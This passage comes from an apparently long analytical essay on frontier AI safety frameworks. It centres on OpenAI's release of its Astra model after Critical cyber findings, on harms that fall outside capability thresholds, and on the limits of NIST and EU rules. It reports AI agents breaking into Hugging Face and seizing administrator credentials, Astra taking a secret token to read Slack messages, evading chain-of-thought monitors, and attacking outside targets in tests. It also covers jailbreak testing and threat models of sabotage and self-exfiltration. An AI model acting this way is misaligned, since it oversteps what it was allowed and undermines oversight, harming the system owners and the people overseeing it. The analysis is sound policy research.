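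Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the first weapons threshold, it plans to keep or improve its protections, including classifiers that detect dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security measures. It expects to meet its industry recommendation for that threshold but does not guarantee it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its original promise to pause training. The company argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Its remaining commitments to match the recommendations depend on what competitors do.

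### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

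In a separate failure, OpenAI's AI agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

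The training pause is weak evidence of what a threshold can do on its own, because the two causes overlap. The later account in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident and links it to repairs in the training systems. The stricter rules for Astra's other workloads follow more directly from the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

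The Hugging Face break-in also shows a limit of the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so by the company's own assessment, the agents that broke in ran on a less capable model. They did the damage during a test, when the framework did not yet require the fullest safeguards in development.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent ones. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In a further test on software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

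OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on real products, supervising it without giving it ideas. It developed a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to that version in another 12 hours. It also succeeded against a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

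An outside firm, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", whereas the system card describes expert trials on two. OpenAI could have argued for the lower level, but it chose the more cautious reading, which makes sense if test results are only a lower bound on a model's abilities.

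### Releasing Astra with limits

OpenAI planned safeguards against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions without permission. To measure resistance to misuse, the company ran prompts designed to talk a model out of its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Part of the gap exists because attacking models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models. These figures cover the model alone, without the classifiers that screen requests and answers in the public product. OpenAI also hired four private firms to attack Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a way around them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches did find new ways to get help with attacks, and it put countermeasures in place.

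To test for danger from the model itself, OpenAI placed decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks. A model could attack a decoy instead of doing its assignment, much as the agents had done at Hugging Face. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack a decoy in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting, and Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so in practice.

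OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement, but limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by security workers in Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. When asked in tests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Because the same model can have different limits for different users, a developer can restrict access instead of choosing between full release and a halt, provided that the checks on users work.

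### What OpenAI had decided in advance

OpenAI wrote the relevant version of its framework in April 2025, sixteen months before Astra's tests. That version defined the danger and the order of the steps but left much of the content unspecified.

| Question | Fixed in April 2025 | Decided in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is Critical cyber capability? | Two alternative definitions | Which tests to use, and whether their results were enough |
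| What happens while the level is uncertain? | Staff start on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Which Astra work to pause and which to continue |
| What happens at Critical? | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls of a Critical standard | The controls themselves, such as stronger isolation, encryption of the model and monitoring of all its tool use |
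| When may the company release the model? | When safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm; leadership decides | That Astra's safeguards did so, and who would get the advanced functions |

The halt was the most demanding of these promises, and it never took full effect. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical and let some training continue under the new controls. By the time it confirmed the level, it had judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI could fairly answer that the halt applies only until it has specified suitable safeguards, which it was doing throughout August. But its August posts describe the new controls and give no test for whether they amount to a Critical standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI slowed down as much as it had promised, although they can see that it did slow down, at considerable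 cost.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, with Astra's status still uncertain, it was only planning a revision that would cover training as well as deployment, so it had to work out its first Critical safeguards while the model that needed them was already being tested. By contrast, when OpenAI added two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, it rated both High for cyber and biology and reused the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

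## Harms that fall below every capability threshold

Astra's system card covers both the model's attack on a browser and how it talks to teenagers about self-harm. The hacking results helped put Astra at the Critical level of OpenAI's threshold policy. Its responses to teenagers could not have contributed to that rating, because the policy has no level for that kind of harm.

### How a harm gets into a threshold policy

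A harm can have a capability threshold only if there is a threat model for it, some missing ability is the bottleneck, tests can measure that ability in a model, and the damage would be severe enough to justify delaying a product. In April 2025 OpenAI turned these conditions into five criteria, drawing partly on a Meta framework. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five, as it does for help with making pathogens.

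| Criterion | What it requires | How help with pathogens meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | A novice follows the model's advice and makes a known pathogen |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Scores on laboratory troubleshooting |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | An epidemic could kill thousands |
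| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill | Novices could not manage the laboratory work |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Damage that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly head off once the outcome has occurred | Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release |

OpenAI defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves many lesser harms to its other safety work.

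California's SB 53 sets a lower floor than OpenAI does. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Read literally, OpenAI's floor is at least 20 times higher for casualties and 100 times higher for money.

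SB 53 adds two conditions that OpenAI's definition lacks. The damage must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done something on a short list. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, that list includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, as well as cyberattacks and crimes such as murder or theft that a model commits autonomously. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the law focuses on catastrophe rather than on more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

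Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write scam messages, and two million people lose $600 each. The total of $1.2 billion exceeds California's figure, but none of it counts under SB 53 because the losses come from two million separate incidents and people committed the thefts. OpenAI's definition has no single-incident rule, but its threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, and $1.2 billion is about 1% of even $100 billion.

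### Six harms against the criteria

The table gives the condition that most clearly keeps each harm out. These are inferences from the criteria, not rulings by OpenAI.

| Harm | What keeps it out |
|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Not net new: employers discriminated long before 2021, with and without software |
| Sexual deepfakes | Severity: each image injures one person or a few |
| Fraud | Severity, and under SB 53 the single-incident rule |
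| Chatbot conversations linked to self-harm | No ability acts as the bottleneck: the danger lies in how a model tends to reply |
| Flattery of users | Severity, and again the lack of a bottleneck |
| Small harms that add up | The single-incident rule in SB 53; for OpenAI, usually the requirement that damage be instantaneous or irremediable |

The hiring tool that shortlisted 30 men and 20 women shows why capability thresholds work poorly for bias. A very weak model, or even a spreadsheet formula, can rank women low. A more capable model might widen the gap or narrow it. Discrimination therefore doesn't start at a particular level of capability at which a developer could promise to act.

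Sexual deepfakes come closer to qualifying. Skilled people could already fake a nude photograph in 2021, but OpenAI's definition of "net new" also covers scale and cost, and a chatbot lets anyone make one in seconds. The damage is arguably irremediable too, because victims can rarely get an image back once it has spread. Sexual deepfakes are excluded because the harm to each victim is too small to qualify. The chatbot Grok was developed by xAI, which has its own threshold policy. In 2026, nudes that Grok produced without the subjects' consent caused outrage around the world, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported.

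In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Over 1 Million People a Week Discuss Suicide With ChatGPT* cites a base of 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figures measure how many vulnerable people use it rather than how many it has harmed.

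Small harms could still add up to reach even OpenAI's floor. If bad replies contributed to a grave injury in one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million weekly cases, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 120 injuries a week and more than 6,000 a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit, so on a plain reading the total would qualify. The company could still object that online forums did similar damage before 2021, or that it can correct a model's replies as soon as it notices a problem. Nobody has established the real rate, so we can't tell whether these harms meet the severity test.

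A capability threshold would be the wrong tool here anyway. It rests on the assumption that danger rises with ability, but a model that understands people better may handle a suicidal user more safely. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, argues that good answers in such conversations depend mainly on whether the model is smart enough, and has the tools, to work out the right response.

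Flattery is another harm that capability thresholds miss. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it, because the new version agreed with users too readily and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The problem was the model's tendency to flatter, which a test of its maximum capabilities would not have detected. The harm is also hard to isolate. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but flattery is only one possible cause.

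### How persuasion entered and left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), did track one harm of a more social kind, persuasion, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It measured a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion the model could provide at almost no cost.

| Level | The model persuades as well as | Effect OpenAI expected | What OpenAI could do with the model |
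|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible | Release it |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable paper, or a talk with an average person | Help for biased journalism, campaigns to get out the vote, typical scams | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Something able to make almost anyone act against their own interest | Control of nation states, loss of secrets | Neither |

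OpenAI applied the levels after safeguards, so it could still release a model that started at High if safeguards brought it down to Medium. Ordinary fraud never blocked a release, even in 2023, because OpenAI rated typical scams Medium.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (February 2025) rated a research agent Medium on persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked its release. The same page listed bias, privacy and hallucinations as areas of risk, but separately from the scorecard and without ratings that could limit deployment.

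On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework. It also created "research categories" for dangers that don't yet meet the framework's five criteria but deserve more study, and included nuclear and radiological weapons but not persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published description of how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

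In the framework, OpenAI gave two reasons for excluding persuasion risks. Many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and the risks don't fit the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI did not say which criterion they fail. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework exists to focus on catastrophic risks and "is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI" (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

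An outside safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* thought the decision was reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its effects are more mixed than those of help with weapons. There is evidence for the second point, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories. A developer that capped persuasive ability would also lose this use.

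Other people quoted in the article disagreed. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children, or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake at a time when language models were growing more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their guidelines just as their systems come close to posing them. The timing fits her description, since OpenAI's models had reached Medium and the next level, High, would have triggered a block. But it doesn't show that OpenAI expected to reach High soon, or that it downgraded persuasion for that reason.

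Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes the fullest case against the change. He accepts that society can deal with many persuasion problems as they come up, and that companies have good reason to leave them out of a framework for catastrophes. But he thinks strong persuasion could be impossible to remedy in practice, because the people who might stop it would be among those persuaded. He also doubts that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level.

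This objection is weak against the Medium level, where the harms resemble ones that police, newspapers and spam filters already handle. It is much stronger against the top two levels, and OpenAI could have kept those and dropped the rest. The severity floor may explain why it didn't. The floor is measured in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A model could swing a national election without killing anyone or destroying property, so the harm might count as zero however serious voters thought it was. SB 53 has the same gap. A company that wanted to include damage to democracy would need a different measure, and OpenAI's 2023 framework had a rough one in its comparison with a country-wide change agent.

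Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its threshold for harmful manipulation later in 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI again recognises the danger of harmful manipulation, including election interference, and lists it as a systemic risk. The framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no result on a persuasion test would move a model from one level to another. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release usually works better than testing beforehand.

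### Usage policies, product law and the EU ban

Defenders of threshold policies can reply that other rules can still address harms outside those policies. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes usage policies that prohibit scams, the promotion of suicide or eating disorders, and dangerous challenges for minors. The company enforces these rules partly with classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. It has also added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, and introduced parental controls and a system that predicts a user's age.

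The reply is convincing for some of these harms. Bias in hiring depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the ranking, so discrimination law and the AI Act's high-risk duties are better suited to it than any test of the underlying model. These rules have gaps, including the EU's postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027, but a capability threshold would not fill them.

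Product law can address sexual deepfakes, but it takes time. On 7 May 2026 the European Commission welcomed a political agreement to ban "nudification" apps, which make nude images of real people (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Legislators had added the ban to a package that the Commission proposed the previous November. The EU published the final text on 24 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December, through new provisions in the AI Act's list of forbidden practices (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

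Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban forbids anyone to market a system for creating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or a system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The second rule can apply to a general-purpose chatbot like Grok. It applies regardless of how capable the system is, so a provider can't avoid it by showing that its model falls below some level. What counts as "reasonable" is open, much as "appropriate" accuracy is elsewhere in the Act.

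The images caused outrage before the political agreement, and the ban began nearly seven months after it. A threshold policy commits a company to have safeguards ready before release, but people who suffer harms outside the thresholds usually have to wait for a law, a lawsuit or a decision by the company to fix its product.

Transparency duties have moved faster, though they do less for victims. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This is the kind of measure OpenAI had in mind when it said that persuasion needs an answer from society. A label may stop a voter from believing a fake video, but it does little for a woman whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her, since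 they may already know it is fake.

### Tests that might block a release

Separate tests are the part of the reply most like a threshold policy, because a company can run them before release. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. It used difficult examples from real use and kept the protections for teenagers switched on. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories.

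A second group of tests covered mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm for users in general. Another program plays the user in a long conversation and adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI checks every reply against its policies and reports the share that comply. This can catch a model that responds well at first but breaks policy after an hour of pressure, which a single question would miss. Astra again improved on Sol. It also handled requests to commit fraud more safely in separate tests of models acting as agents, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

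These are serious tests, and they cover several of the harms that the threshold policy leaves out. However, they measure compliance with OpenAI's own policies, and *GPT-6 Astra* notes that following those may or may not be what a user needs. It also suggests that very high scores on eating disorders could reflect answers that are too cautious to help.

It is harder to establish whether a bad result could stop a release. In May 2025, after the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even where it couldn't measure them precisely. The Astra card mentions a "safety bar" that the model's behaviour should meet, but its accounts of the teenage and mental-health tests compare Astra with an older model and name no minimum score. By contrast, the card describes a set of alignment evaluations as "blocking", meaning that Astra had to pass them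 before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely. Because Astra's results were good, they don't show whether bad ones would have stopped its release.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with its 3 October replacement. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on hard mental-health conversations and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI picks such cases because its models handle them badly, so 27% understates how often the August model replied acceptably to distressed users. But OpenAI created both tests for the October launch, so it could not have used them to hold back the August model, which millions of people used for seven weeks.

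GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September 2026, comes closest to a test of the rule. It scored lower than its predecessor on self-harm conversations with users under 18. The drop was not statistically significant, so releasing Luna was defensible, and most sensible rules would have allowed it. OpenAI has not published how large a drop would have been too large, though it did publish a figure, 31%, for laboratory troubleshooting in virology, where the worry is a novice with a pathogen.

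## Dangers that a list of properties does not record

Property lists have a gap of their own. A model can score well on every listed property and still be dangerous, because the properties describe how well a system does its job and not what the job makes possible. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The properties on a list describe how well a system does its job.
2. A model's danger depends on what people could do with it, and on what it could do by itself, whether or not that is part of its job.
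3. Training that makes a model better at its job can also make it more capable of harm.

If all three hold, property scores and danger can rise together, and good scores don't show that a model is harmless.

### Astra's two sets of results

OpenAI reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) better than GPT-5.6 Sol and showed fewer signs of misalignment. Astra was also OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. The system card has figures for both.

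| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: answers to clinicians' questions, out of 100 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Security: refusals of jailbreaks seeking the most severe biological help | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Security: hidden instructions that misdirected the model within 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Safety: unintended harmful outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Safety: higher-severity misalignment flags per task | 0.135% | 0.063% |
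| Hacking: programs fully reverse-engineered within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Hacking: long attack operations completed at least once, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |

The jailbreak row exaggerates the improvement for the same reason as the cyber refusal rates did. Fairness, which depends on the particular use, is missing. Transparency got worse, because Astra's working notes reveal less about its misbehaviour than Sol's do. Astra is therefore an imperfect example of high scores on every property, but most of the properties that OpenAI measured improved along with its hacking ability.

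The misalignment flags come from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending while another program simulated the tools. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above and Sol 73 times. In one case Astra, asked to investigate duplicate notifications, took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

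Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made Astra's score look better than it should. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% fewer flags than Sol to 57% fewer.

These are rates per task. If staff gave Astra about 2.15 times as many tasks as Sol, both models would get about the same number of flags (34 × 2.15 ≈ 73), and people tend to give more work to a better model. Astra could also do more damage when it oversteps, because it is better at breaking into systems.

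Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a few customers in April 2026. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the company's view that Mythos was its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure" and probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats Anthropic's analogy that careful, experienced mountaineering guides may put clients in more danger than careless novices, because experienced guides take them on harder climbs.

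Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Better alignment lowers the chance of an attempt, while greater skill can raise the chance of success. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models. This is fairly good evidence that the risk rose, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product. The evidence from Astra is more limited, because it shows that the model's capacity for harm rose, but not that the public faced more risk after OpenAI added safeguards.

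The two cases also support the premise about training. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos on security tasks. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, all of which customers want from a coding assistant.

### What "safe", "secure" and "robust" cover

The premise that properties describe only how well a system does its job is the easiest to attack, starting with NIST's definition of "safe". NIST writes that AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A system that did its job perfectly but poisoned a river would not meet that definition.

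But somebody has to define the conditions under which a failure rate is measured. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was fake, so its behaviour in real systems may not match either figure. Still, a provider could honestly report the result from either set of conditions, even though one failure rate is about 30 times the other.

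"Secure and resilient" mostly concerns threats to the system itself. NIST describes a secure system as one that maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A paying customer who gets Astra to write an attack on a hospital may have authorised access, and nobody has breached Astra. NIST extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data", but defines it as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event. A model that helps a criminal while continuing to serve other customers has not stopped functioning normally.

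The robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act protect the operation of high-risk systems, but they do not limit what a correctly working system may be able to do. Under the article, as the European Commission reproduces it, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example by means of backups. The cybersecurity part covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.

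For a hacking model, this kind of robustness can add to the danger, because recovering from a failed approach is as useful to an attacker as it is in a debugging assistant. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra a known software flaw to exploit. Astra failed, then recalled a different flaw and used it to run its own code on the target.

### Internal use and stolen weights

Many of the listed properties concern people who use a product or are affected by it, such as job applicants who need an explanation. A model used only inside the company that built it may have no such people around it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver of the break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud. In a separate test that day, another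 internal model, from the same family as Astra, found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential.

NIST's advice on priorities could lead a reviewer to give such models less attention. In *Framing Risk*, NIST suggests that systems may call for lower initial priority if they are designed to interact only with other computer systems and are trained on non-sensitive data. A hacking agent nearly meets the first condition, although a large model's training data may well include personal information. NIST adds that regular reassessment still matters, because systems that never interact with people can have downstream effects on safety.

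Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Mythos for coding and data generation, and the company wrote a threat model for this internal use under its threshold policy. The threat model covers the risk that a model with wide access could tamper with the company's systems or decisions in ways that make later disasters more likely. Anthropic examined six ways this could happen even if no customer used the model, including sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data for future models, and a model copying itself out of the company.

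Theft creates a different problem because most of a product's protections are separate from the model's weights. Someone who stole Astra's weights would have the model without OpenAI's classifiers, account checks or monitors. The model would still have its trained refusals, but a capable thief could try to remove them with further training. If that worked, Astra's 98.2% refusal rate would offer little reassurance. OpenAI's low-refusal test versions show that a model can have the knowledge without the refusals.

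NIST lists the theft of models among common security concerns, alongside the theft of training data and "other intellectual property", which makes it sound mainly like a loss to the owner. NIST does not tie the strength of the protection to what a thief could do with the model. OpenAI made that connection when it tightened security around Astra.

The AI Act's property rules also place the duty on a firm that may be unable to reduce the danger. A company that sells a hiring tool may rent its language model over the internet and never hold the weights. It could meet every requirement of Article 15 without making those weights any harder to steal.

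### No product yet, and no point at which to stop

When OpenAI first warned about Astra's cyber capabilities, the model had no customers, and reviewers had no finished product whose accuracy or fairness they could judge in use.

NIST encourages developers to consider safety from planning and design onwards, so its framework does not exclude this stage. But NIST warns that early measurements may differ from later ones and that developers often don't know how others will use a system. This matters less for a capability test. OpenAI did not need to know who would buy Astra to find out whether it could break into a well-defended browser.

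Property scores also do not show when to stop. NIST describes trustworthiness as a spectrum, and most of Astra's property results, taken alone, were reasons to continue. NIST calls for stopping where catastrophic risks are present, but it leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so one developer with Astra's results could halt and another could carry on. OpenAI's policy also left much to judgement, but it required safeguards during development after a Critical finding.

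### Reading misuse into "safe"

Defenders of property lists can reply that this interpretation is too narrow. NIST defines "safe" in terms of endangered lives rather than job performance, and its account of resilience explicitly mentions misuse. NIST's original plan for the framework also called for attention to harm from "intended uses, secondary uses, and misuses". Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues at Berkeley welcomed this in their comments to NIST, and wrote that considering intended uses is necessary but not sufficient for identifying important risks.

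Risk management can also cover new hazards without changing the list of properties. NIST later issued a generative AI companion to the framework, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reproduces. The companion covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An organisation that follows it can list Astra's hacking skill as a risk alongside biased output and work on both.

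This reply refutes the claim that property lists cannot cover dangerous capabilities. The premise about job performance does not hold for every line of NIST's text. It more accurately describes what people measure when they have only the list, because the broad reading of "safe" depends on several things that the list does not supply.

A reviewer needs a threat model, since "misuse" could mean anything from a student cheating in an exam to a criminal shutting down a power grid. The reviewer also needs tests of what the model can do with its safeguards off, because the safeguards may not constrain a thief or an insider. Someone must decide in advance which test result would require action and what that action would be. The duty has to begin during development, before there is a product to review. A developer that added all of this to the "safe" entry in its list of properties would have written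 a threshold policy.

NIST's framework allows a developer to do so but does not require it. EU legislators did not rely on a broad reading of robustness to deal with powerful models. Nolte and colleagues therefore analyse the security of general-purpose models with systemic risk under Article 55, not Article 15.

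## The dispute over present harms and catastrophic risks

Many people who study discrimination or labour conditions think threshold policies are too easy on companies, and many who worry about catastrophe think the same of lists of trustworthy AI properties.

### The case against thresholds

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited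 their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they described the harms of AI as "real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

No company had a threshold policy when this objection was made, but it also applies to those policies. The developer decides which harms are serious enough for its strictest safeguards. It picks rare harms that mostly haven't happened yet, so people already hurt by its products have to rely on weaker rules.

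Much of this criticism is accurate. OpenAI wrote its own criteria, and they leave out discrimination, most fraud and sexual deepfakes. The claim that companies chose to focus on catastrophes because that definition would never constrain them is harder to believe, since OpenAI restricted work on Astra and delayed its release. But models were further from the thresholds in 2023, when companies first made these promises, and in February 2026, when Anthropic's models were much more capable, the company rolled back its promise to pause.

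Critics also call the threat models speculative. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

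Testers can check some of the steps in a threat model, which is the best reply to the charge that catastrophic risks are speculative. In cybersecurity, several of these steps have now happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Astra developed a working attack on a widely used browser. OpenAI's evidence in biology is still mostly test scores, so the word "speculative" fits better there.

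Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate species or a superintelligence. In another essay, on artificial general intelligence, they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They were not writing about company safety policies, but if a technology's effects depend mainly on how people adopt it, capability tests are of little use for predicting when harm will occur. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their policy advice as reducing uncertainty and building resilience. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

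Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden economic change but a much weaker reason to ignore misuse, because a hospital may take years to adopt a new system, while an attacker needs only one working copy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Resilience and thresholds can also work together. Backups help a hospital whichever model an attacker uses, and delaying a model's release gives the hospital more time to install them.

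A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the argument also does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs.

### Testing the distraction claim

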